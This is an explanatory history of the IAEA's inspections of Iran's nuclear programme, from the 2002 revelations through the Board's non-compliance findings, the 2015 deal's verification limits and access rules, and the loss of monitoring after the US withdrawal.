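# The IAEA and Iran's nuclear programme, from the 2002 revelations to 2026

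## How did Iran's undeclared nuclear work come to light and reach the Security Council?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based organisation linked to the United Nations, checks whether states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. Since 2002 its inspectors have tried to establish what nuclear material and plants Iran has and what Iran has done with them. They report to the Director General, who heads the staff and passes their findings to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states that votes on findings and resolutions about a country. The Board found that Iran had broken its agreement with the Agency in September 2005 and again in June 2025. It reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006 and again in September 2026. The first referral came three and a half years after the 2002 revelations, and the Board had known the main facts for more than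 two of those years.

### What Iran owes the inspectors

Iran ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1970. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Article III also requires them to accept IAEA safeguards, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) explains. Iran's safeguards agreement, in force since May 1974, requires the country to declare its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Inspectors then compare Iran's accounts with what they can weigh, sample and seal. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2020), describes the task as verifying that Iran's declarations are both correct and complete. Completeness is much harder to check because routine inspections go to declared sites.

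The Additional Protocol addresses that weakness. IAEA members drew it up in the 1990s after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme. A state that accepts the protocol gives inspectors more information and lets them into places it has not declared.

A fuel programme and a bomb programme look most alike at the enrichment stage. In natural uranium, about one atom in 140 is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest are uranium-238. An enrichment plant spins uranium hexafluoride gas (UF6) in centrifuges to separate the lighter isotope from the heavier. Most power reactors need 3 to 5% uranium-235, while a bomb needs about 90%. To reach 4%, or one atom in 25, a plant must remove about 115 of the 139 other atoms that accompany each uranium-235 atom. Removing only about two dozen more produces weapons-grade uranium, and the same kind of machine can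 do it.

The Agency measures danger by the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 25 kg of contained uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg in uranium enriched below 20%. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against the common habit of treating this amount as the minimum needed for a bomb.

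Inspectors also need to know about a new plant early. Code 3.1, a clause in the technical arrangements that accompany a safeguards agreement, sets when a state must provide the plant's design. Iran's 1976 version required this 180 days before nuclear material entered the plant. In 1992 the Board asked for a stricter version, modified Code 3.1, under which the duty begins as soon as a state decides to build. Iran accepted it only on 26 February 2003.

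### From Natanz to Kalaye Electric

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. A month later Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General of the IAEA, asked Iran's vice president, Reza Aghazadeh, about both sites and was promised a visit. The visit was planned for October but took place in February 2003. At Natanz ElBaradei saw a nearly finished pilot enrichment plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and a commercial plant under construction for more than 50,000. At Arak Iran was building a plant to make heavy water. In May Iran told the Agency that it would also build a reactor there that used heavy water. Such reactors run on natural uranium and produce plutonium, which can be used in bombs, as can highly enriched uranium.

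ElBaradei gave the Board three reports that year, in June (GOV/2003/40), August and November (GOV/2003/75), all titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*. In none of them did he treat the construction of Natanz as a breach. The 1976 rule did not require Iran to declare a plant until 180 days before uranium arrived, and the safeguards agreement does not cover heavy water plants. Iran fed UF6 into the first centrifuge at the pilot plant on 25 June 2003, so the 180-day deadline would have fallen in late December 2002, two months before Iran declared the plant, but ElBaradei did not include this in his June list of failures.

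The breaches he did list began in 1991, when Iran imported about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium compounds, including 1,000 kg of UF6, without telling the Agency. Iran admitted this in February 2003, after China, the supplier, had confirmed the sale. It argued that it did not have to report the import because the uranium came to less than one "effective kilogram", a unit that weights material by its enrichment. The Agency put the shipment at 0.13 effective kilograms, but the one-kilogram threshold determines only whether a state must give advance notice of an import. Iran had to report the import regardless of the amount, and declare the laboratory that received the uranium and the experiments that used it.

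In March 2003 inspectors also noticed that one of the small cylinders of UF6 gas weighed less than Iran had declared. Iranian officials attributed the loss, 1.9 kg in all, to leaking valves, and later added that the storage area reached 55°C in summer.

Meanwhile the Agency was asking about the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. Iran said that it had made centrifuge parts there but that the site had never held uranium. A parts workshop is not a nuclear facility under the safeguards agreement, so the Agency requested access by appealing to Iran's stated policy of transparency. Iran replied that only the Additional Protocol would make such a visit obligatory. Inspectors entered part of the building in March and all of it in May, but could not take environmental samples until August. These samples are swipes of dust, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in individual particles.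 By August, the Agency noted, there had been "considerable modification of the premises", but the swipes still carried particles of low and highly enriched uranium that did not match Iran's declared stock. Swipes from the Natanz pilot plant, taken before Iran brought any uranium into it, had already shown other kinds of particles.

Iran revised its account of the programme in stages. In February 2003 officials said that Iran had begun the programme in 1997 and developed it domestically, using open literature and computer simulation. The Agency's centrifuge specialists visited in June, recognised an early European design, and judged that Iran could not have reached the level they saw at Natanz without tests using UF6. In August Iran moved the start of the programme back to 1985 and acknowledged that it had received centrifuge drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987. In a letter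 of 21 October, it admitted that it had tested centrifuges with UF6 at Kalaye Electric. Those tests had used the missing 1.9 kg of UF6, and Iran had invented its story about the valves to conceal them.

Iran said that the highly enriched uranium particles had arrived on second-hand imported parts, and by September 2005 the Agency judged that its results tended to support this for most of them. This made the particles weaker evidence than they first appeared. They showed that Iran's first declaration was false, but not that Iran had made highly enriched uranium.

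By November, the known undeclared work included 18 years of work on centrifuges, 12 years on laser enrichment, and the separation of a small amount of plutonium from uranium irradiated in a research reactor. Iran had earlier written off some of the uranium used in these experiments as lost in processing. ElBaradei wrote in the IAEA's November report that Iran had followed a policy of concealment until the previous month. He wrote that there was "no evidence" to date linking the undeclared work to a weapons programme, but that, given the past concealment, it would take time to conclude that Iran's nuclear programme was wholly peaceful.

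The phrase "no evidence" caused an immediate quarrel. John Bolton, the US under secretary of state for arms control, called the statement impossible to believe. The IAEA's spokesman, Mark Gwozdecky, answered "We stand by the report", according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Taken literally, the sentence described what inspectors had in November 2003, after an inquiry into uranium accounts and centrifuges. The Agency investigated suspected weapons work later and delivered its final assessment of that work only in December 2015. Still, the wording was unfortunate. Concealed enrichment and plutonium separation are some evidence of a weapons programme, though well short of proof, and readers who wanted to clear Iran could quote half the paragraph and omit the rest.

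### When a breach becomes non-compliance

ElBaradei had reported "breaches of [Iran's] obligation to comply" with its agreement, but had not used the term "non-compliance", which has legal consequences. Under Article XII.C of the Statute, the Agency's founding treaty, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds that non-compliance has occurred, it calls on the state to remedy it and reports the case to all member states, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The article uses "shall" throughout, which makes these steps binding, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*. Under a separate provision, Article III.B.4, the Agency notifies the Security Council of any question within the Council's competence.

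The term "non-compliance", on which referral to the Security Council depends, has no agreed definition. VCDNP (2022), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, attributes this partly to differences in terminology between the Statute of 1956, the NPT of 1968 and the model safeguards agreement of 1972. Article 19 of the safeguards agreement, for example, lets the Board report a state when the Agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted to weapons. Lawyers can argue from this that a state should not be referred to the Security Council for reporting failures alone. Goldschmidt (2009), who ran the Agency's safeguards department during the Iran investigation, disagreed in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*. He held that failures to declare material over many years, or under deliberate concealment, must count as non-compliance whatever word the Director General chooses.

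The Board's response to undeclared nuclear work in other countries had varied. In March 2004 it found Libya, which had confessed to a weapons programme, in non-compliance and referred it to the Council "for information purposes only", with praise for its cooperation and no penalty. South Korean scientists had enriched uranium and separated plutonium in undeclared experiments, and Egypt had failed to declare imported uranium and irradiation work. In those two cases the Board issued only a chairman's summary and made no finding. Goldschmidt considered both to be non-compliance in law and thought that political considerations had protected South Korea, then a party to the talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons. He also noted that, unlike Iran, neither country had a policy of concealment. Iranian officials could still cite the two cases as precedent, and they maintained that no inspector had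 ever concluded that Iran was in "non-compliance".

### Two years of waiting

In November 2003 the United States wanted the Board to find Iran in non-compliance, but Britain, France and Germany had already struck a bargain with Iran. Their foreign ministers had gone to Tehran on 21 October, where Iran agreed to suspend enrichment, sign the Additional Protocol and answer the Agency's questions. In return, as the agreement is commonly understood, the three would not seek a referral to the Security Council at the next Board meeting. According to Goldschmidt, the Board held back mainly because Iran kept these promises. In its resolution of 26 November, the Board deplored Iran's breaches but avoided the term non-compliance. It also threatened to consider "all options" if further serious failures came to light, as Nakamura and du Preez recount in *Iran and the IAEA*. PBS (2003) reported that the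 US ambassador, Kenneth Brill, told reporters the Board had acknowledged non-compliance anyway, while Iran's foreign ministry claimed the resolution proved Iran had been truthful.

The suspension was unstable from the start. In the summer of 2004 Iran announced that it would resume some of the work, in November it agreed to a fuller halt, and on 8 August 2005 it restarted uranium conversion, the production of feed gas for centrifuges, at Isfahan. The Board asked it to stop. On 24 September, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, the Board adopted resolution GOV/2005/77, which found that Iran's failures "as detailed in GOV/2003/75" constituted non-compliance (IAEA, 2005). The resolution applied a legal term to facts the Board had known for 22 months. The suspension had broken down in the meantime, but the same resolution described it as voluntary and not legally binding.

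Even then the Board put off the report to the Security Council. In the IAEA's *Transcript of the Director General's Press Statement on Iran* (2005), ElBaradei said he had reported a breach and it was for the Board to judge whether it amounted to non-compliance. He called when and how to involve the Council "clearly a policy judgement". Russia, which abstained, complained of "ambiguous assessments" in the resolution, according to a Russian government press release (2005).

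India is the clearest case of a state voting against its own legal opinion. In its *Explanation of Vote on Draft Resolution on the Iran Nuclear Issue* (2005), published by the Embassy of India, the government called a finding of non-compliance "not justified" but said it had voted for the draft because it left time for diplomacy and kept the matter in Vienna. Two months earlier, India had agreed the outline of a civil nuclear deal with Washington. Tom Lantos, a senior Democrat in the House of Representatives, had warned that Congress would not support the deal if India held back on Iran. India's ambassador told the Associated Press that India had almost voted the other way for fear of seeming to give in to pressure, as Rediff, an Indian news site, reported. In 2007, Stephen Rademaker, a former US official, said that India's votes against Iran "were coerced". The newspaper *The Hindu* reported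 his remarks, and the World Socialist Web Site (2007), a partisan outlet, then gave them prominence. The resolution would have passed without India, but India's vote made the majority look broader than the usual Western bloc.

Linzer (2004), in *IAEA Leader's Phone Tapped*, reported in the *Washington Post* that the Bush administration had dozens of intercepts of ElBaradei's calls with Iranian diplomats and was searching them for grounds to remove him. Three officials who had read them saw no sign of misconduct, though some in the administration thought he was coaching Iran through a crisis. According to Pomper, in *ElBaradei Unopposed for Third Term*, part of the Western complaint was that he would not say that Iran's violations should lead to a finding of non-compliance. No rival candidate came forward, and he won a third term in 2005. He continued to report breaches and left the Board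 to decide whether they amounted to non-compliance.

In January 2006 Iran took steps to resume enrichment. On 4 February a special session of the Board adopted resolution GOV/2006/14, reporting Iran to the Security Council, by 27 votes to 3 with 5 abstentions. Iran Watch's *IAEA* vote tally (2006) lists Cuba, Syria and Venezuela as voting against. The majority was larger than in September. Ten seats had changed hands since then, but a comparison with the leaked list of the September votes shows that the new members cast only as many yes votes as the departing members had. The additional votes came from Brazil, China, Russia, Sri Lanka and Yemen, which had all abstained in September. Their support required one more delay, since the Council would take no action until after the Board's March meeting, as the German broadcaster DW reported.

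Goldschmidt defends the legality of the Board's delay in reporting Iran's non-compliance, noting that the Statute sets no time limit for reporting a finding and that the Board need not make one if it judges that the circumstances do not warrant it. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* rejects the argument based on the missing deadline because its proponents wanted to prevent a report, not merely postpone it. The practical case for waiting is stronger than its critics allow. Iran applied the Additional Protocol, without ratifying it, from December 2003 to February 2006, and its centrifuges stood idle for much of that time. Inspectors learned a good deal under those terms. The U.S. government's *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006) presents the postponements of September and November 2005 as a chance for Iran to choose diplomacy. But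 because the finding came when talks broke down, Iran could present it as punishment for restarting work that its safeguards agreement allowed. That would have been much harder if the Board had made the finding in November 2003 and referred it to the Security Council for information only, as it did with Libya four months later. It is impossible to know whether Iran would still have agreed to the suspension.

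### What the referral brought

Iran responded immediately by announcing that it would end its voluntary cooperation and pursue full-scale enrichment. Inspections continued under the safeguards agreement because it was still binding, but according to the IAEA (2025), Iran stopped voluntarily applying the Additional Protocol that same February. As a result of the referral, inspectors lost access to undeclared locations just as the Council began to consider what those locations might contain.

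The Council adopted six resolutions in four years.

| Resolution | Date | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 1696 | 31 July 2006 | Demanded that Iran suspend enrichment and reprocessing |
| 1737 | 23 December 2006 | Banned trade in sensitive nuclear and missile goods and froze some assets |
| 1747 | 24 March 2007 | Banned Iranian arms exports and froze more assets |
| 1803 | 3 March 2008 | Added travel bans and wider trade controls |
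| 1835 | 27 September 2008 | Repeated the demands without new sanctions |
| 1929 | 9 June 2010 | Barred sales of major weapons to Iran and tightened curbs on missiles, banking and shipping |

The suspension had been voluntary, but the Council made it a legal obligation under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the part that allows for sanctions and force. The steps the Board had asked Iran to take also became binding, as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2013) records.

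Iran kept building. In April 2006 it announced that it had enriched uranium to reactor grade at Natanz. In March 2007, in response to resolution 1747, it told the Agency that it would return to the 1976 version of Code 3.1, which the Agency held Iran could not do unilaterally. In September 2009 Iran disclosed a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow near Qom, days before the American, British and French leaders publicly denounced the site. By mid-2010 Iran had produced more than two tonnes of low enriched UF6, and it had been enriching some of its stock to nearly 20% since February.

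## What did the 2015 deal let inspectors verify, and how well did it work?

Iran kept enriching uranium under sanctions until 2013, when Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani as president and his government accepted an interim agreement. Iran reached the full settlement in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union, a group that diplomats call the E3/EU+3. Under the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work and much closer inspection, and the others promised to lift their nuclear-related sanctions.

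Sanctions relief could begin only when the IAEA reported that Iran had taken the required first steps. The agency reported this on 16 January 2016. Relief began that day, and the Security Council's earlier resolutions on Iran lapsed. The deal also included a procedure for restoring the sanctions, known as snapback. A government that believed Iran was in serious breach could complain and, after about five weeks of talks, take the complaint to the Security Council. The sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them off. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Britain, France or the United States could bring the sanctions back without persuading Russia or China. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025.

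### Limits that inspectors could measure

Most of the limits were on things inspectors could count or weigh. For 15 years Iran could keep no more than 300 kg of UF6, enriched to at most 3.67%. Uranium makes up 67.6% of UF6 by weight, so the limit was equivalent to 202.8 kg of uranium, the figure inspectors used in the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2018). At 3.67% enrichment, that much uranium contains about 7.4 kg of uranium-235.

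Those 7.4 kg are about a tenth of a significant quantity at this level of enrichment. Even if Iran had enriched its whole stock to weapons grade without losses, which no real plant can do, it would have had less than a third of the 25 kg that makes a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium.

A large plant could rebuild a small stock of enriched uranium quickly, so the deal also limited centrifuges. For ten years Iran could run no more than 5,060 at Natanz, all of them IR-1s, its oldest model. It put the surplus into storage and could take a machine out only to replace a broken one, after inspectors had confirmed the failure. It could test a few newer models, but had to remix their enriched and depleted output through welded pipes so that no enriched uranium built up. American officials estimated that under these limits Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one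 bomb, up from two or three months.

Iran could keep 1,044 centrifuges at Fordow, its plant inside a mountain, but could not enrich or store any uranium there for 15 years. At Arak, Iran removed the calandria, the vessel that holds the reactor core, and filled its openings with concrete. Iran was to build a smaller reactor there with outside help. Under the agreed design, the fuel would contain about 850 g of plutonium-239 after about 250 days of operation. That isotope would make up 78% of the plutonium in the fuel, whereas weapons designers want more than 90%. Iran also agreed to send the reactor's spent fuel abroad throughout the reactor's lifetime and not to extract plutonium from any spent fuel for 15 years.

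### From the mine to the centrifuge

These limits covered only what Iran had declared. To build a bomb in secret, Iran would have needed uranium, a plant to convert it into gas, centrifuges and somewhere to run them. So the negotiators added monitoring at several points along the supply chain.

| Stage | What inspectors could do | What it could reveal | Due to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ore concentrate | Follow all of it, mined or imported, to the conversion plant at Isfahan | Uranium diverted to a secret conversion plant | January 2041 |
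| Centrifuge rotors and bellows | Number and count the parts; watch the machines that make them | Parts going to a secret enrichment plant | January 2036 |
| Stored centrifuges | Keep them under seals and cameras | Removal of machines | January 2031 |
| Natanz | Visit daily; measure enrichment with online monitors | Enrichment above 3.67%, or changes to the piping | January 2031, or later for the monitors |
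| Fordow | Visit daily | Uranium on the site | January 2031 |
| Plans for new plants | Receive designs under modified Code 3.1 | A decision to build that Iran had not reported | No end date |
| Undeclared places | Visit under the Additional Protocol | Hidden material or nuclear work | No end date, but Iran had not ratified it |

Monitoring ore concentrate closed a gap in ordinary safeguards, which apply in full only when uranium is pure enough for fuel-making or enrichment, as the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) explains. Before that stage, a state reports little more than certain imports and exports. Inspectors also went beyond ordinary safeguards by monitoring rotors and bellows. Rotors are the spinning tubes of a centrifuge, and bellows are the flexible joints between their sections. These parts contain no uranium, but Iran could not equip a secret enrichment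 plant without them.

An online enrichment monitor sits on a pipe and measures the gamma rays from uranium-235. It compares this signal with the pressure and temperature of the gas to calculate the enrichment continuously, whereas a sample sent to a laboratory can take weeks to analyse. Electronic seals transmit their status to inspectors within the site, so a broken seal shows up before the next visit.

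Inspectors could use cameras and part numbers to track centrifuge rotors and bellows only from the date of the first inventory, which Iran supplied itself. If Iran had left out parts it made earlier, this monitoring would not have revealed them. Inspectors would have needed a tip-off or a visit to the building where the parts were kept.

### Twenty-four days

The rules for such a visit caused one of the loudest disputes about the deal. For example, a member state might give the Agency satellite pictures and purchase records that suggest centrifuge work in a warehouse Iran has never declared. The Agency first decides whether to believe this evidence. Yukiya Amano, who became Director General in 2009, said that information from governments was sometimes "simply wrong" and that the Agency acted on it only if it seemed credible (Amano, in *Challenges in Nuclear Verification*). If the Agency believes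 the evidence, it explains its concerns to Iran and asks for clarification, but this exchange has no deadline.

If Iran's answer does not settle the matter, the Agency requests access in writing and gives its reasons. Iran and the Agency then have 14 days to reach agreement. Iran can open the warehouse or propose another way to resolve the concern, and the Agency decides whether that is good enough. If they cannot agree, the case goes to the Joint Commission, on which Iran and its seven partners have one vote each. The commission must meet within three days of a request, according to an annex published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. It has seven days to advise what Iran must do, by consensus or by five votes. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU together had five votes, so Iran, Russia and China could not block them. Iran then has three days to comply.

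If Iran still refused access after 24 days, nobody could force it to let inspectors in. A dissatisfied government would have to begin the complaint procedure, which could take up to 35 days unless the parties extended it, and then wait 30 days for the Security Council. Sanctions could return about 89 days after the written request for access.

Critics objected that 24 days gave Iran time to clean up. This was less of a concern for work with uranium, because the swipes from Kalaye Electric had shown that uranium particles can survive a refurbishment. Computer work and tests with ordinary explosives leave far less behind. The 24 days were also a maximum for disputed cases. In *IAEA Director General on Iran Nuclear Deal*, a speech at Harvard in November 2017, Amano said that under the Additional Protocol inspectors could normally enter a site within 24 hours, and sometimes within two. The protocol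 sets no comparable deadline for settling a dispute with a state that refuses access, so the deal strengthened the Agency's position in such disputes.

### Closing the inquiry into weapons work

The Agency also had to settle the older question of whether Iran had worked on a bomb. In November 2011 Amano had set out twelve areas of concern in an annex to his report on Iran (GOV/2011/65). Much of the evidence came from documents supplied by member states. The documents described work on detonators and a project to fit a spherical payload into the nose of the Shahab 3 missile. The Agency had compared them with information from other sources, including its own inspectors and Iran, and called the combined information "overall, credible". Amano later stressed that he had never said it was correct.

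Ten rounds of talks between January 2012 and May 2013 produced no agreement on how to proceed. On the day of the 2015 deal, Amano and Iran signed a "road-map" with a tight timetable. Iran would provide explanations by 15 August, all meetings and visits would end by 15 October, and Amano would deliver his conclusions by 15 December.

The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) describes several Iranian explanations that did not hold up. Iran said, for example, that it had developed fast-acting detonators to prevent accidents with explosives, and listed five such accidents. The Agency found that these accidents did not match the timing or nature of the detonator work. Iran then listed six more, at least one of which did not seem to involve a detonator. The Agency judged that the detonators had features relevant to a nuclear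 weapon, but acknowledged that they also had growing civilian and conventional military uses.

Parchin, a military complex, was harder to assess. Member states had told the Agency that Iran installed a large cylinder there in 2000, built to contain explosions of up to 70 kg of high explosive. The Agency first asked to visit the building in February 2012. Later satellite images showed Iran covering the building, demolishing five nearby structures and scraping the ground. When Amano entered in September 2015, he found no cylinder but saw signs of recent refurbishment. Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives. Samples showed no trace of those chemicals but did contain two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to prove anything. The Agency concluded that Iran's activity at the site had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened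 there. Iran had more than three years to alter the building, whereas the deal's new access procedure would have allowed it 24 days.

Overall, the Agency found that Iran had carried out a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003. Some work continued afterwards, including computer modelling between 2005 and 2009, but none of it went beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some technical skills. The Agency had no credible indications that such work continued after 2009 or that Iran had diverted nuclear material for it. Iran continued to deny ever having had a coordinated weapons programme. The Agency had learned nothing new since 2011 about four of the twelve areas, including missile integration and preparations for a test, except that two workshops named in the documents existed.

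On 15 December 2015 the Board adopted by consensus the IAEA's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action implementation and verification and monitoring* (2015), resolution GOV/2015/72, which noted that Iran and the Agency had completed the road-map on schedule and that "this closes the Board's consideration of this item". The Board did not say that Iran's answers were adequate. It also ended its twelve earlier resolutions on Iran, including the 2005 finding of non-compliance and the 2006 referral, from the day sanctions relief began.

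The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, said that Iran's cooperation was "certainly not sufficient" to close the file, as Murphy and Nasralla (2015) reported in *U.N. Watchdog Decides to Close Nuclear Weapons Probe of Iran*. The best evidence that the outcome was political is the deal itself, in which the six governments promised in July to submit a resolution to the Board "with a view to closing the issue", five months before Amano delivered his assessment. In *Adoption of the IAEA Board of Governors Resolution on Iran's Nuclear Program*, US Secretary of State John Kerry (2015) answered that the Board could now turn to verifying the deal, which banned any return to nuclear weapons work. Closing the file also removed an important obstacle to putting the deal into effect, according to RFE/RL's *IAEA Closes Decade-Long Probe Of Iran's Nuclear Program*.

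The Board made a political choice, but the Agency's staff did not give Iran the finding it wanted. Four years of pressure had yielded little, and inspectors gained far more access from the deal than they were likely to get by prolonging the dispute. The Agency also kept its right to investigate new evidence. Still, the Board could have closed the item while recording that Iran's answers were incomplete. Member states had told the Agency that Iran kept full records when it halted the work in 2003, but inspectors never obtained them. Israel seized a large archive of these records in Tehran in 2018.

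### What inspectors found from 2016 to 2018

Iran kept within the main limits from January 2016 until the United States withdrew in May 2018. On 14 May 2018 Iran had 123.9 kg of enriched uranium, about 61% of the amount allowed, containing at most 4.5 kg of uranium-235. Natanz had no more than 5,060 centrifuges installed, and Iran had not enriched uranium above 3.67%. Inspectors found no nuclear material at Fordow.

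The exceptions concerned heavy water, of which Iran was to keep about 130 tonnes. Its stock reached 130.9 tonnes in February 2016. In November it was 0.1 tonnes too large, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Reports on Iran Nuclear Deal*, and Iran told the Agency that it planned to ship heavy water abroad. The parties had described the 130 tonnes as an estimate of Iran's needs, so it was debatable whether the figure was a strict ceiling. The excess had little military value while Iran had no reactor at Arak to use it in, but detecting it shows how closely the Agency was measuring.

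The IAEA inspected Iran heavily by international standards. In 2018 Iran had 21 of the world's 721 safeguarded facilities, or 3%, but received 385 of the Agency's 2,195 inspections and 41 of its 183 "complementary accesses", the visits that the Additional Protocol permits. These figures include the months after the American withdrawal. In March 2018 Amano said inspectors were spending 3,000 calendar days a year in Iran and had placed about 2,000 seals there. About half of the surveillance images the IAEA collected worldwide came from Iran.

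Olli Heinonen, Goldschmidt's successor as head of the safeguards department, was less impressed. In *IAEA Inspections in Iran under the JCPOA* (2017), written for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank critical of the deal, he accepted that inspections had risen from 211 in 2013 to 402 in 2016. But he noted that the working days spent on them had fallen from 2,170 in 2015 to 1,042 in 2016. This is a fair correction to the claim that inspection had simply doubled, but weak evidence that inspectors were missing things, because by 2016 Iran had put most of its centrifuges into storage and instruments had taken over some of the measuring. Heinonen himself pointed out that the figures excluded tasks specific to the deal, such as monitoring rotor production.

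The Agency was much more certain about declared material than about anything hidden. Amano told his Harvard audience that he was confident of detecting undeclared work "in a timely manner". The Agency was more cautious in its formal reports, which stated that it had verified that Iran was not diverting declared material, but that its evaluation of whether Iran had undeclared material or activities "remained ongoing". Iran was not unusual in this. At the end of 2018, 129 states had both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force or provisionally applied, and the Agency had ruled out undeclared work in only 70 of them.

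The Agency reported in May 2018 that its inspectors had visited every place they needed to see, so the 24-day procedure apparently remained untested. But the Agency also wrote in the same paragraph that "timely and proactive cooperation" over access would enhance confidence, which suggests that some visits took more effort than others.

### Military sites, Section T and the expiry dates

Heinonen wrote that an IAEA staff member had told journalists inspectors had not visited any military site since the deal took effect. Amano would neither confirm nor deny such reports, because the Agency keeps the locations of its visits confidential. He said inspectors go where they have signs of nuclear material, related equipment or expertise, whether or not the site is military. This is a sound rule for choosing sites, since visiting bases without specific evidence would waste effort and give Iran grounds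 to refuse. But Amano's answer left outsiders unable to judge whether the Agency had avoided military sites or had no reason to visit them.

Of all the commitments in the deal, inspectors were least able to verify those in Section T, where Iran promised not to do certain work useful for designing a bomb, such as simulating a nuclear explosion on a computer. Amano said that the Agency had clear authority to check these commitments, but acknowledged that Section T does not mention verification or access and that inspectors relied on the Additional Protocol instead. That protocol works best where there is nuclear material or equipment to find, and a computer model needs neither. When the Agency asked about explosives modelling in 2015, Iran replied that the work had military uses and declined to discuss it. In May 2018 the Agency reported only that its verification of Section T "continues",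 without saying what it had found.

Heinonen also wanted fuller reports. Amano replied that earlier reports had been longer because Iran was then violating Security Council resolutions, which were no longer in force. He added that safeguards information is confidential and that he would tell the Board about any violation. His answer explains why the Agency was free to publish less, but doesn't justify doing so. The Agency had published much more before 2016, when it also had a duty of confidentiality. Fuller reports would have helped the deal's defenders as well as its critics, since Iran was keeping to the main limits.

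The last complaint was that the limits would expire. The cap on centrifuges at Natanz was due to end in January 2026, and the caps on enrichment and the uranium stock in January 2031. Amano answered that "the sun does not set on IAEA safeguards", because Iran's safeguards agreement would remain in force as long as Iran belonged to the NPT. That is true, but the main worry was that Iran could run a larger enrichment plant once the limits ended. Inspectors could monitor a large plant as accurately as a small one, but it could produce material for a bomb much sooner after they raised the alarm. The Additional Protocol was not secure either. Iran was applying it provisionally and had promised only to seek ratification from its parliament by October 2023. It had already stopped applying the protocol once, in 2006.

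## What did inspectors lose after the United States left the deal?

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018 and began restoring American sanctions. UN News' *Iran deal represents ‘significant verification gain’* (2018) noted that he objected to the expiry dates of the deal's limits; he did not accuse Iran of exceeding them. He also argued that Iran could reach the verge of a bomb "even if Iran fully complies", according to The Iran Primer's *Exiting the Deal Part 1*. The next day Amano (2018) confirmed in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano Following President Trump's Announcement* that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments. Both men could be right, because inspectors could report only on Iran's compliance with the limits, not on whether the limits were strict enough.

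Iran observed the limits for another year. On 8 May 2019 its Supreme National Security Council announced, in *SNSC in a Statement Addressing Nuclear Deal Parties* (2019), that Iran would ignore the caps on enriched uranium and heavy water. It gave the remaining parties 60 days to restore Iran's oil sales and banking links. The caps had become harder to meet a week earlier when, as the National Iranian American Council pointed out, the Trump administration revoked the waivers that let foreign buyers take Iran's surplus of both materials.

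Iran took further steps about every two months. In July it exceeded the limits on its stock and on enrichment, in September it expanded its work with advanced centrifuges, and in November it resumed enrichment at Fordow. On 5 January 2020 it declared that its programme was no longer "subject to any restrictions in the operational sphere", according to the IAEA. Inspectors kept their access throughout, so they could measure each breach as it happened.

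Rouhani argued that none of this amounted to leaving the deal. He relied on a clause in which Iran had said it would treat renewed sanctions "as grounds to cease performing its commitments" in whole or in part. The clause fits what happened, since the United States had reimposed the sanctions it had agreed to lift. Britain, France and Germany answered that they had kept their own promises, and in January 2020 they opened the deal's complaint procedure. But the clause covered only commitments under the deal, so it could not release Iran from its 1974 safeguards agreement.

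By then, Iran and the Agency were in two disputes. One was over the deal's extra monitoring, which Iran soon ended. The other was over uranium at places Iran had never declared, and Iran would have had to answer the Agency's questions about those places even without the deal.

### The monitoring that Iran ended

In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist who had led Iran's past weapons work, and Iran blamed Israel. Within days parliament passed a law that required enrichment to 20% and an end to monitoring beyond the safeguards agreement unless sanctions eased. Iran began enriching to 20% at Fordow in January 2021. On 23 February it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, modified Code 3.1 and the deal's monitoring rules.

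Rafael Grossi, who had succeeded Amano as Director General in December 2019, flew to Tehran just before the deadline and negotiated a compromise. The cameras installed under the deal would run for up to three more months, but Iran would keep the recordings and hand them over only if the United States lifted its sanctions. Iran extended the arrangement by a month and then let it lapse, although most of the cameras kept running. Inspectors never received the recordings. In June 2021 sabotage at a centrifuge-parts workshop in Karaj damaged the cameras there, and Iran could not later produce the recording from one of them. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 cameras, along with the online enrichment monitors at Natanz.

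The safeguards agreement still gave inspectors access to declared uranium. In late May 2025 they were visiting Natanz and Fordow, and they had verified all the 60% enriched uranium Iran had produced. But inspectors also rely on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record, from seals, cameras and visits, of where things are. The IAEA reported that by then they had lost it for centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate, and could not restore it.

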